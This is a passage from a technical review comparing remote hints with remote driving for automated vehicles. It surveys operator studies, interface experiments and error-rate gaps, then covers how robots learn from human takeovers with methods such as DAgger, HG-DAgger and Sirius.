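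6. **Communication.** Assistance tolerates dropped connections and delay, so it suits remote stretches of highway with a weak network.

Hans and Walter write that their evaluation "confirms" their hypotheses that remote driving suits roadworks and longer distances, that assistance suits weak networks, and that the better choice in bad weather depends on the task. But they reached these conclusions by reasoning and did not measure hints, takeovers, delays or errors.

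Some of the conclusions follow almost directly from the definitions, since a person who can perform the whole driving task can do more in a changing scene than one who can only advise. A trucking operator needs to know whether that extra ability is worth the added delay, error and staff, but the analysis doesn't weigh the benefit against these drawbacks. Hans and Walter acknowledge that trucking may not need full remote driving. They also leave to future research the question of when a remote driver can safely take over a moving vehicle, although part of the advantage they see in remote driving depends on the answer.

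### Hints to a moving vehicle

Their case against assistance depends largely on the claim that an assistant can help only after the vehicle has stopped. If that were true, every request would interrupt the trip and possibly the traffic behind. Other researchers make a similar assumption. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes remote assistance as guidance for a vehicle that enters a minimal risk condition.

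Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine teleoperation experts to lay out the steps of a remote intervention. Five described remote driving, and four of them included a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition before the person stepped in. The other four described remote assistance, and three of them included the same step. Most of these experts therefore expected the vehicle to stop first with direct takeover as well as with hints.

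Company accounts contradict the strict claim. Hans and Walter give Aurora's driverless trucks as an example of their use case. Aurora (2026) told Senator Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A truck that still has to leave the freeway must have sent its request while moving. Waymo likewise states that its system stays in control and keeps making decisions while it waits. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the system resolves most of its questions before an agent answers, and sends some requests even when it could confidently proceed.

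However, a system can be in control of a stopped vehicle, so these statements don't show how often Waymo's cars keep moving. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation and then wait for the answer. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, answers came slowly and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported in its own letter that remote sessions usually happen when the vehicle is stopped or moving very slowly.

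A legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that a system should be classified as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for human help. A system that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3. The commentary's author did not know what Waymo's system does while it waits.

Vehicles therefore often stop when operators give hints, but hints don't inherently require a stop. Takeover can have a stricter requirement. Tesla lets its operators drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and can't drive it faster than 10 mph.

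### What 17 teleoperators would tell the vehicle

Tener and Lanir (2024), in *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, began by asking operators what they would want to tell a stuck vehicle, whereas the workshop and the truck analysis began with designs that engineers had already defined. Of the 17 participants, 13 had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, one had spent more than three years driving such a vehicle by joystick while watching it directly, and three developed teleoperation systems in close contact with operators.

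In video calls of about 75 minutes, each participant watched nine short simulated scenes, heard a description of a tenth, and named the high-level commands they would use. The ten scenes were:

- a street covered in tiles
- a slow vehicle ahead
- an animal in the road
- a fallen tree
- unclear lane markings
- a police officer redirecting traffic
- an unwell passenger
- a merge into heavy traffic
- bad visibility
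- a flat tyre

The researchers merged commands with the same meaning, such as "continue" and "go ahead", and dropped any with fewer than three mentions. They sorted the rest into six groups: communication, the route, the vehicle's pace, changes of driving mode, camera views, and position within or between lanes.

Communication is the largest group, with about a third of the roughly 600 mentions. It includes calling the police or a tow truck, speaking to passengers, and sounding the horn. Much of this work does not depend on the choice between hints and takeover. For example, somebody has to talk to an unwell passenger with either design.

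Many of the other commands are contextual hints of the kinds engineers had proposed. "Bypass" selects a manoeuvre and lets the vehicle plan the path, although several participants wanted the vehicle to propose paths for them to choose from, as in collaborative planning. "Plot alternative route" closely resembles waypoint guidance. "Follow orange lanes" identifies which markings apply when the vehicle sees two sets, without specifying a movement.

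The most frequent command was "take manual control", with 72 mentions, ahead of "continue" with 51 and "reroute" with 45. Participants mentioned manual control about four times each on average, although the interviews were meant to find commands that would make it unnecessary in most cases. Some of this may be habit, since most participants had driven vehicles remotely. The counts also depend on the scenes, and a set with more fallen trees and fewer medical problems would have produced a different order.

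Tener and Lanir later showed seven of the participants mock-up screens for the fallen tree, the police officer and the heavy traffic. Most thought the commands practical and sufficient for these scenes, but the discussion exposed several problems:

- Five of the seven preferred manual control for merging into heavy traffic. One wanted to be able to change an action at once, for example if a motorcycle entered the junction.
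- Five were reluctant to use "continue" at the fallen tree, and most thought it too risky in heavy traffic.
- One participant asked whether "progress slowly" meant moving a fixed distance and stopping, or creeping forward without a set end.
- "Gap keep", which tells the vehicle to follow another at a set distance, might arrive after the other vehicle has driven away.

The question about "progress slowly" affects safety because an operator and a vehicle's software could interpret the command differently. A refusal check might not detect this, since both interpretations may be safe when the command arrives.

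Interviews like these can show which commands operators want and which they find unclear, but not whether the commands work. The simulator also couldn't show a deep puddle or a police officer's hand signals. Tener and Lanir acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that assistance has an advantage over remote driving in particular situations, and they expect future workstations to offer both.

Wolf and Diermeyer had nine experts rate 57 items of information an operator might need, from 0 for irrelevant to 2 for necessary. One group rated them for remote driving and the other for remote assistance. The average rating was only 0.22 points higher for remote driving, and both groups rated camera video 2 for the intervention phase. The remote driving group gave more importance to sound from the cabin, and the assistance group to the map and route. Groups of four and five people are too small to show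 that the 0.22-point difference is real, but similar ratings make sense because an operator has to understand a scene before answering a question about it.

### Which situations suit which design

Together, these judgements give a rough division of the work:

| Situation | Favoured help | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| False obstacle on a clear street | Hint | Brecht and colleagues' experts |
| Parked vehicle in the way, with the free space in view | Hint | Brecht and colleagues' experts |
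| Toll station, or a new route around bad weather | Hint | Hans and Walter |
| Weak or unstable network | Hint | Brecht and colleagues' experts; Hans and Walter |
| Roadworks | Takeover, though hints ranked close behind in Munich | Brecht and colleagues' experts; Hans and Walter |
| Turn or merge through dense traffic | Takeover | Brecht and colleagues' experts; five of Tener and Lanir's seven |
| Long stretch with poor markings or a poor view | Takeover | Brecht and colleagues; Hans and Walter |
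| Sudden danger from a moving object | Neither | Hans and Walter |

The choice between a hint and a takeover depends mainly on whether the scene will stay the same while the operator answers, and whether one answer is enough. Roadworks are the hardest case to classify because they vary so much in both respects. A single row of shifted cones needs one answer about one lane, but a long site with workers directing traffic may need a new decision every few metres.

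Some situations fit two rows of the table. A truck that must merge in dense traffic where the network is weak needs a remote driver but lacks the connection for one. It would have to wait for a gap that its own software accepts, or take another route.

The mix of situations also changes as the software improves. Motional wrote to Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% now, because its vehicles have got better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Static obstacles are where the experts most clearly favoured hints. If other companies' software improves similarly, a growing share of the remaining requests may come from changing scenes, where the experts preferred takeover. But these figures are shares, not totals, and Motional handles all of its remaining requests without takeover.

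## What experiments with human operators found

The experts in Munich expected hints to be quicker and less tiring than takeover. A proper test would have the same people solve the same problem both ways, but researchers have rarely run one. Most experiments compare one kind of hint with another, or one kind of remote driving with another, so their results are more useful for designing an interface than for choosing between hints and takeover.

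### Hints against takeover

Brecht and colleagues found only one study that compared a hint with direct control, Feiler's *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz* (2022). Feiler tested perception modification, where the operator corrects the vehicle's model of its surroundings. He trained the participants first, then measured their mental workload with each method. His measures included the Driving Activity Load Index questionnaire and physical signs of strain such as changes in skin conductance. Perception modification put less mental load on the operators than direct control did.

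This supports the experts' ranking, but only for one kind of hint, designed for false or harmless obstacles. It doesn't cover busy junctions, where the experts preferred takeover. Low workload also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because an operator can find the task easy and still make the dangerous mistake of marking a real obstacle as free space.

The vehicle may not catch that mistake. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, by Feiler and Diermeyer, describes a prototype whose software ignores every detection inside the area that the operator marks as drivable. The hint therefore switches off the refusal check where the operator might be wrong. As a safeguard, the operator first sees a preview of the vehicle's new path and has to confirm it. Feiler and Diermeyer also recommend a low speed limit, and they make the operator responsible for watching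 the marked area and withdrawing the mark if something enters it. This means the operator can't move on to another request while the vehicle is passing through.

Feiler and Diermeyer tried the prototype on five simulated cases. Four contained a false obstacle, which in one case was a metre in front of a real one, and the fifth contained only a correct detection. Operators could clear the false obstacles and recognise when the vehicle was right to stop. These were feasibility tests with no comparison group, and the researchers left workload to later studies.

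Another experiment used both designs, but for different problems. In the HAVOC project, which *Introducing ROADS* summarises, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. For two events, they drove the truck with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants wanted to see all the way around the truck and were unsure when it could resume driving itself. That uncertainty is a drawback of takeover, since a vehicle that receives a hint never gives up control. Because the events differed, the experiment can't show which design would have handled any one of them better.

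### Steering the vehicle or sending it a path

Researchers have done more to compare different forms of takeover. Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024), in *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, had seven teleoperation experts drive a one-tenth-scale car around a track about 30 metres long. In one version, they steered with a wheel and set the speed with buttons on it. In the other two, they made a path by clicking points on a map, with either a mouse or a stylus on a touchscreen, and then controlled only the speed. The car followed the path but did not detect obstacles, so the person did most of the driving.

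The median lap took 80 seconds with the wheel, 101 with the mouse and 111 with the touchscreen. The experts still liked the mouse best and the wheel least. The median workload score was 34 with the mouse and 53 with the wheel. The paper calls this difference significant but reports a p-value of 0.2033, well above the usual limit of 0.05, so either the number or the description is wrong.

The time difference is probably due more to planning than to driving. The car's top speed was 0.35 metres per second, equivalent to about 13 km/h for a full-size car, and at that speed 30 metres takes 86 seconds. People using the wheel must have driven at close to top speed throughout and cut some corners, as the test supervisor noticed. The other versions took longer mainly because people had to place the points. With a faster car, planning would take a larger share of the total time.

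Nobody hit anything, but this is very weak evidence of safety. With only seven laps per method, a true collision rate as high as 35% of laps would still produce no collisions about one time in twenty. The track was also wide, the experts had already seen it, and nothing on it moved. One participant felt better able to respond to unexpected events with the wheel, but the experiment did not include any such events.

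The case for sending a path is stronger when the connection is slow. Feiler and Diermeyer cite a study by Gnatzig in which operators working with a 600-millisecond video delay kept a vehicle steadier by sending it trajectories than by steering it directly. According to Wolf and colleagues, the same approach did not shorten the trip in a test drive with a real car. A simulation study that Brecht and colleagues review also found that trajectory guidance worked better than direct control under delay and on slippery roads, but took longer. These results fit the prediction from control theory.

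A delay of 600 milliseconds is long compared with the average round trip for a small test message on a mobile network, which Neumeier and colleagues, cited by Feiler and Diermeyer, measured at 45 to 59 milliseconds. Video takes longer because the system also has to capture, compress and display each image. The trajectory experiments show which method works better with a long delay, but they don't show how long the delay can be before a person can no longer steer safely. That limit depends on the vehicle's speed, the road and the network, so a single figure for all remote driving would be misleading.

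Shared control has the most direct evidence of a safety benefit. Brecht and colleagues found four studies comparing it with direct control. Two reported fewer collisions and two reported greater efficiency; one study reported both. But the operator sometimes has to work out why the vehicle has overruled a command. The safety benefit should also be smaller when the vehicle needs help because its perception is faulty.

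### Choosing, clicking or drawing a hint

*Introducing ROADS* reports the most detailed experiment on hints. The 23 participants had no experience of remote operation, were 24 years old on average and played video games for about 13 hours a week. They guided simulated vehicles through highway roadworks by choosing a path the vehicle proposed, clicking waypoints, or drawing a line with the mouse. Between one and four vehicles requested help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through. Each person handled 30 requests in 12 runs.

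The researchers call drawing the line "trajectory guidance", which the Munich researchers count as remote driving. In this experiment, however, the vehicle controlled its own speed and avoided collisions with all three methods of entering the path, so all three work as hints. The vehicle did not check whether the path made sense or led out of the roadworks.

| Measure | Choosing a proposed path | Clicking waypoints | Drawing a line |
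|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs needed without zooming out | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability out of 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |

Participants did best on every measure when they chose a proposed path. They missed more requests when they had to draw one, and the gap widened sharply with four vehicles. Vehicles also strayed more than a third further from the lane centre when participants clicked or drew the path, though this measure partly favours the proposed paths because they followed the lanes.

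The paper's account of satisfaction is confusing. According to the abstract, satisfaction was lower with path planning, and according to the conclusion, people were most satisfied when handling two requests. But in the results, lower scores mean greater satisfaction. By that scale, people were most satisfied with path planning, and more satisfied with one request than with two.

Much of the advantage comes from requiring fewer inputs. It also depends on the vehicle being able to propose a usable path, which it always could in this experiment. A vehicle that gets stuck because it can't find a path may have no usable one to propose. The researchers therefore recommend using proposed paths by default, with waypoints as a backup.

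In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml tested a different set of hints at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 watched videos of six real driving scenes, recorded from a car in the rain. Each person used three methods on every scene: labelling an obstacle as free space, a static object or a dynamic object; drawing a path around it with a touch pen; and tapping waypoints around it with the pen.

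| Measure | Labelling the obstacle | Drawing a path | Tapping waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per request | 28 s | 34 s | 36 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 21 (lower is better) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| User experience score (higher is better) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. According to the abstract, workload and usability did not differ significantly either, but the results section reports significantly lower workload for labelling and a better experience with drawing than with waypoints. Participants liked waypoints least, and the researchers recommend dropping them.

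People preferred clicking waypoints to drawing a path in the highway simulation, but preferred drawing in Karlsruhe. The equipment and the length of the path probably explain the difference. Drawing a short curve around one obstacle with a pen is easy, but holding down a mouse button to trace hundreds of metres of road is tedious, especially when each vehicle needs ten or more strokes at the standard zoom. Wolf and colleagues' experts found clicking with a mouse more usable than clicking with a stylus, so the device affects usability even when the method is the same. A poor result with one version of a hint is therefore not enough reason for a company to reject that kind of hint.

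*Introducing ROADS* also gives some idea of how many vehicles one person can help at once. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. The researchers suggest that one to three may be appropriate. But their participants were fresh, the sessions were short and the simulated network had no delay, so the results are closer to a best case than an ordinary shift.

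### Commands tested by experienced operators

The participants in the highway experiment were new to remote operation, but those in *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) knew the work. Tener and Lanir turned the commands from their earlier interviews into a tablet interface with 175 screens. Of the 14 people who tested it, 12 had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles and two had developed teleoperation systems. They worked through three scenes: police blocking a road, a merge into heavy traffic and a static obstacle.

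Thirteen of the 14 participants considered commands such as "bypass from left" a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. Four of those 13 said it depends on the situation, and one estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten. At the busy junction, four of the 14 preferred a steering wheel and pedals. One of these four also objected to plotting a route because it meant creating "something static in a dynamic world".

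The interface scored 2.8 for overall usability on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), almost the same as the average for other systems. It scored 3.5 for information quality, somewhat worse than the average of 3.0. Participants rated it 0.9 for usefulness and 1.1 for satisfaction on a scale from −2 to 2.

These scores show that experienced operators were open to the idea, but not that it works. The prototype was a series of still images with clickable areas. Users couldn't judge the speed of other vehicles or draw a route freely, and the interface had few ways to deal with mistakes. Tener and Lanir first argue that commands shorten remote sessions and improve safety, but later acknowledge that both points remain open. After sending a command, an operator still has to watch until the vehicle has carried it out. Tener and Lanir plan to compare commands directly with remote driving by having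 non-experts solve the same scenes both ways.

Tener and Lanir also propose that the operator should be able to overrule the vehicle about a logical barrier, such as a solid line or a shadow it mistakes for an object, but not about a physical one, such as a wall or a deep puddle. This is sensible but hard to apply, because a vehicle often asks for help when it can't tell a shadow from a puddle.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

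Situation awareness means knowing what is in a scene, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. A remote operator has to build this awareness from nothing each time a new vehicle connects. One of Tener and Lanir's experts particularly liked seeing the relevant traffic signs on the screen, because an operator otherwise starts without any context.

In the Karlsruhe experiment, labelling an obstacle needed only a couple of taps, yet people took an average of 28 seconds from accepting a request to submitting the answer. They must have spent most of that time watching the video and deciding what to do. Drawing or tapping a path added only about five to eight seconds, so a faster input method can save relatively little time. People got quicker over the session, partly because scenes were repeated. Some scenes took longer on first viewing, especially those with pedestrians or other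 vulnerable road users.

The simulated highway vehicles asked for help at about 120 km/h with 200 metres of path left, enough for six seconds of driving. In 28 seconds at that speed, they would have covered more than 900 metres. A vehicle on a highway therefore has to detect the problem much earlier or slow down while it waits for help.

Parr, Harvey and colleagues argue from an analysis of operators' tasks that stopping the vehicle is useful because it gives the operator time to understand what has happened. A remote driver who takes over needs the same understanding before moving off, and then needs additional time to drive. None of the experiments described here measured how long a remote driver needs before it is safe to start.

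People disagree about what they need to see. Every participant in Karlsruhe gave the front camera the highest possible relevance score, 7 out of 7. The side mirrors averaged 5.0, the vehicle's speed 2.6 and the map 1.7. But Tener and Lanir's experts asked for more control over the map and for cameras covering every direction, probably because they also had to consider U-turns and new routes, while the Karlsruhe participants only had to get past an obstacle in a recorded video.

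More information on the screen doesn't help if the operator overlooks or misreads it. Three of the 14 experts said the video drew so much of their attention that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. Another participant misread the indicator showing who controlled the vehicle and thought control was passing to the passenger. An operator who made this mistake with a real vehicle might stop watching it too early.

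Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have measured the consequences of operators misjudging moving traffic. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) had 37 licensed drivers assist a simulated vehicle at a busy urban intersection, sometimes in fog. They compared the driver's view with views from above and from behind the vehicle, and recorded decision times, distances to oncoming vehicles and collisions. The camera view affected how quickly people decided, but the best view depended on the scene.

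In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants decided when a vehicle could make a difficult left turn. Drawing boxes around relevant road users improved situation awareness and reduced collisions, particularly in fog and under moderate mental workload. The 2026 experiment confirmed that the boxes help in poor visibility.

These two experiments test hints in the kind of scene where the Munich experts thought hints were weakest. They show that a person can contribute to a collision without touching the controls, by giving clearance at the wrong moment. In the simulation, the vehicle's own checks did not prevent every such collision. Neither experiment included a remote driver making the same turn, so it is unknown whether direct takeover would have led to more or fewer collisions.

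### When the machine suggests the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. It is a particular concern for hints because operators find it easiest to help when the vehicle works out most of the solution and they approve the result.

*Introducing ROADS* could not measure this risk because at least one of the proposed paths was always correct. Eye tracking provides only limited evidence about it. With several requests waiting, people spent slightly more than 60% of their viewing time on the main display and about 30% on a second vehicle's camera. These shares hardly changed between the three methods, so ready-made paths did not draw people's eyes away from the main display. But the data record only which panel people looked at, not whether they checked what lay beside the proposed path.

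The boxes around road users carry a similar risk. They help when the vehicle has detected all the relevant road users, but it draws no box around a pedestrian it has missed. In fog, an operator who has learned to rely on the boxes may miss that pedestrian too, and so may the refusal check. The operator is supposed to judge the scene independently, but every aid based on the vehicle's perception makes that judgement a little less independent.

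A yes-or-no question could narrow the operator's attention further. Suppose a vehicle at roadworks sends the operator the question "Is the left lane clear?" The lane is empty, but a worker at the roadside is signalling for traffic to wait. "Yes" would be correct, but it could lead the vehicle to proceed when it should wait. An operator asked "What should the vehicle do?" might be more likely to notice the worker, but would probably take longer to answer.

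None of the experiments described here compared yes-or-no prompts with open questions. A fairly simple experiment could show the same scenes to two groups, give one group a yes-or-no prompt and the other an open question, and place the hazard outside whatever the prompt mentions. Comparing the share of people in each group who noticed the hazard would measure the effect of the question type. A third group that drove the vehicle remotely would show whether takeover makes people look more widely or steering takes up the attention they need for looking.

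### Why the error rates are still missing

The operator error rates in the safety formulas remain unknown, and these experiments were too small to estimate them. The 23 participants in *Introducing ROADS* handled 690 requests in total. Even if the researchers had looked for dangerous paths and found none, the true rate could have been as high as one in 230. In Karlsruhe, 18 people gave 324 answers, and the researchers recorded how long the answers took but not whether they were right.

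A large enough experiment is feasible. If one hint in 1,000 and one takeover in 200 led to a dangerous act, researchers would need about 2,900 interventions with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 interventions per person, that is just under 100 people per design, or somewhat more because one person's mistakes tend to be similar. *Introducing ROADS* had about a quarter as many people per design.

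Size alone would not make the result reliable. Participants in a simulator know that a mistake can't hurt anyone, and three of Tener and Lanir's experts worried that a game-like display could make even real operators careless. Novices may make mistakes that training would prevent. But they work in short sessions with frequent problems, while a real operator might sit through a quiet night before a difficult request arrives. Because the scenes are scripted, researchers can only test people on the hazards they have thought to include.

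## What robots learn from hints and from takeovers

When a person helps a stuck machine, the system can record what happened, and engineers can use this "intervention data" to train the machine to manage alone next time. If the training works, the machine requests help less often, so it needs fewer staff and operators have fewer chances to make mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from robot arms, because researchers can let an arm fail repeatedly, for example by dropping a coffee pod, and count the failures.

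### What each kind of help records

Suppose a remote driver takes 30 seconds to steer a vehicle past the shifted cones, and the system logs the controls 20 times a second. The log holds 600 pairs, each with a state (what the sensors showed) and an action (the steering, throttle and brake commands). If a remote assistant instead answers that the right lane is closed, the log gains one label attached to some sensor data, and the vehicle then drives itself.

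| | Direct takeover | Contextual hint |
|---|---|---|
| What the log holds | Many states, each with the person's action | A label, a choice or a sentence, plus the machine's own actions |
| What it teaches directly | How to move | What something is, or which option to pick |
| What it leaves out | Why the person moved that way | How to do something the machine can't yet do |

The 600 pairs provide much less information than 600 independent examples would, because neighbouring pairs are nearly identical. The steering would also look the same whether the driver avoided the right lane because of the cones or a pothole, so a network that copies it may associate the manoeuvre with the wrong cause. The label identifies the cause, but it helps only if the vehicle can already drive competently in the left lane.

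Network delay can subtly spoil takeover data. By the time a command reaches the vehicle, the image the driver was reacting to is out of date. If the log pairs the command with the newest image instead, a neural network trained on it learns to steer too late. At 10 mph, with 250 milliseconds of delay each way, it would steer 2.2 metres too late. Engineers can fix this by matching each command to the image the driver saw, but the log will still contain any weaving the delay caused.

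### Why copying a demonstrator compounds errors

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy a person. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the machine does from what it senses. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, a person demonstrates the task and a network learns to predict the person's action in each recorded state. Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. When the policy makes a small mistake, the machine reaches a state that the demonstrator never visited, where another mistake is more likely.

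*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how much worse than its demonstrator an imitating policy can perform. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task and *ε* the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in a state the demonstrator would visit. If the penalty at each step is at most one, the policy's expected total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as *T*²*ε*. *T* is squared because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and more steps that can go wrong after it.

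Suppose a robot arm makes 100 decisions per task and errs once in 1,000 decisions while it is in familiar states. If it never recovers from a mistake, every later step is wrong too, and it averages about 4.9 wrong steps per task. Doubling the task to 200 decisions raises the average to about 19, nearly four times as many. If the arm recovers within three steps of each mistake, it averages about 0.3 wrong steps in the short task and 0.6 in the long one. In this example, the ability to recover prevents far more wrong steps than a modest reduction in the error rate *ε* would.

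Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to teach recovery:

1. An expert performs the task, and a policy learns to copy the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert labels the states it visited with the action the expert would have taken.
4. The system adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and goes back to step 2.

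With enough rounds, the extra cost grows roughly as *uTε*, in proportion to the length of the task, *T*. Here *ε* is the error rate on states that the learning policies visit, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts correctly from then on. The improvement therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. A car that drifts towards the kerb can steer back, so *u* is small. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

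Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A policy trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added about 1,000 labelled moments per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell. In a Super Mario game, a policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the recordings had no examples of getting free.

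### Takeovers as a practical form of DAgger

DAgger is hard to use with human experts. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, point out that for a 30-second task controlled 20 times a second, a person would have to label 600 states after every attempt, guessing the right motion for each without feeling the robot respond. Some versions of DAgger switch control between expert and policy at random during an attempt, which feels to a human driver like a lag in the steering.

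In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes over, brings the vehicle back to a safe state and returns control. The system adds only the person's driving to the training data, so each takeover demonstrates how to recover from a mistake the policy made.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All three methods started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 recorded actions. On five fixed obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the plain copy collided once and left the road six times. The published rates imply that the DAgger policy and the plain copy each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that collides once per kilometre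 on average would still drive a kilometre without a collision more than a third of the time, and Kelly and colleagues caution that the data are too limited for statistical confidence.

Mandlekar and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with simulated arms that people controlled remotely by moving a smartphone. In the threading task, the arm picked up a rod and inserted it into a ring. In the coffee task, it put a pod into a machine and closed the lid. Operators first gave 30 demonstrations. They then either supplied more full demonstrations or watched the robot and took over when it struggled, in three rounds. The amount of additional human control was about the same either way. The researchers tried each saved policy 50 times and reported the best average success rate over three training runs:

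| Training data and method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Takeovers plus the robot's own actions, equally weighted | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Takeovers alone were about as useful as ordinary demonstrations. The large gain came from also keeping the robot's own actions and sampling the two kinds of data equally often, which Mandlekar and colleagues call intervention-weighted regression. When they applied it to the threading data collected with HG-DAgger, success rose from 75.3% to 87.3% without any new human work. A company that saves only the minutes when a person was driving therefore loses the record of the vehicle's own actions, which this method also needs.

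One operator supplied all the threading data and three supplied the coffee data. The policies also received the exact positions of the objects, which real robots have to estimate from camera images.

### Why takeover data are skewed

People take over in unusual places and do unusual things there. Suppose a vehicle crosses the centre line 0.1% of the time in ordinary driving, but remote drivers cross it 40% of the time because they are usually steering around something. If a network is trained only on their driving, line-crossing is 400 times as common in its training data as in ordinary driving. With unlimited data, the network could learn to cross only when an obstacle is in the way, but with a few hundred takeovers it may learn to cross even when the road is clear.

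Mandlekar and colleagues write that training a robot arm without its own successful actions can change its behaviour a good deal, so that it makes new mistakes where it used to succeed. Including those actions keeps the new policy close to the old one, and the robot still reaches the difficult points from which people have shown it how to continue.

A takeover also happens only if somebody notices a problem. If a vehicle passes too close to a cyclist while nobody is watching, the log contains no takeover, and a training method may treat the pass as good driving. An anxious operator causes the opposite error by taking over when the vehicle would have managed. Hints don't remove this bias, because the vehicle's software usually triggers the request for help. If it classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it doesn't send a request, so nobody labels the mistake.

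The person and the machine may also have different information. Kelly and colleagues distinguish the full situation, which the expert in their method can see, from the narrower observation that the policy receives. If a driver in the car swerves because of a siren and the policy receives no audio, the policy learns to swerve without the input that explains why. Remote operators have a small advantage as teachers because they mostly see the same camera images the policy receives, but they lose that advantage when they act on outside information, such as a phone call from the police.

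### What the moments before a takeover reveal

A takeover also shows that the person disapproved of what the machine was doing just before it. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) uses this information in a system called Sirius. The operator in the study took about two seconds to react, long enough for 15 robot actions, so Sirius gives no weight to the last 15 actions before each takeover, which probably include the mistake. It gives half the total weight to the person's corrections, weights the original demonstrations by their share of the data, and gives the remaining weight to the robot's other actions.

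The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds of training, it outperformed the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The simulated results were worse when training treated the actions before a takeover like any others, or when it gave corrections much more or much less than half the weight.

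The simulated results are more reliable than the larger real-world gain. Liu and colleagues used 100 trials per saved policy and three training runs in simulation, but only 32 trials and one training run per method on the real arm. With 32 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A single operator also made all the corrections for each task, so the two-second rule may fit that person's reactions better than other people's.

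The rule would not transfer directly to a driverless taxi that stops and requests help. The last two seconds before a remote driver connects would show a stationary car, and the decision that led it into a dead end might have come a minute earlier. Discarding those seconds would do no harm, but engineers would have to search further back for the mistake.

Sirius also saved storage by discarding the attempts with the fewest takeovers first. On the nut-assembly task, training on 500 of more than 3,000 attempts matched or beat training on all of them. This suggests that some driving data may be much more useful than the rest, although a fleet also needs data from ordinary driving to offset the skew toward takeovers.

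Kelly and colleagues also used takeovers to set an uncertainty threshold for a driving policy. The policy consists of several networks, and its uncertainty is measured by how much they disagree. The researchers recorded the uncertainty each time a person took over and averaged the later readings to get the threshold. When they started simulated drives in states above the threshold, the collision rate was 12 times higher than in states below it. A vehicle could use such a threshold to decide when to ask for a hint, before anyone has to take over.

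*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) develops this idea on a humanoid robot. A person adds small corrections during eight to ten attempts at each task, and the states just before each correction train a gate that decides when the robot should adjust its motion. The robot then learns by trial and error what the adjustment should be, using the corrections as a guide to which kinds of motion to try rather than simply copying them. The researchers gave each method only 12 trials per task, so a method that succeeded in nine would have a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 91% for its success rate.

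Sirius needs a person to watch the robot constantly, so one operator can't supervise many robots. In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures and call for a person. After two rounds of retraining, the share of time under human control fell by 23.3 percentage points with ARMADA, compared with 8.8 points with Sirius. ARMADA started with a higher share because it rewinds the robot to an earlier position before the person takes over, and that higher start accounts for part of its larger fall.

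All of these methods except the correction gate mainly teach the robot to copy. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and learns from a reward for success. It stores human demonstrations and takeovers together with the robot's own attempts. A robot trained this way can in principle outperform the person who corrected it, because the reward depends on the result, not on how closely the robot imitates the person.

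### Learning from answers and spoken corrections

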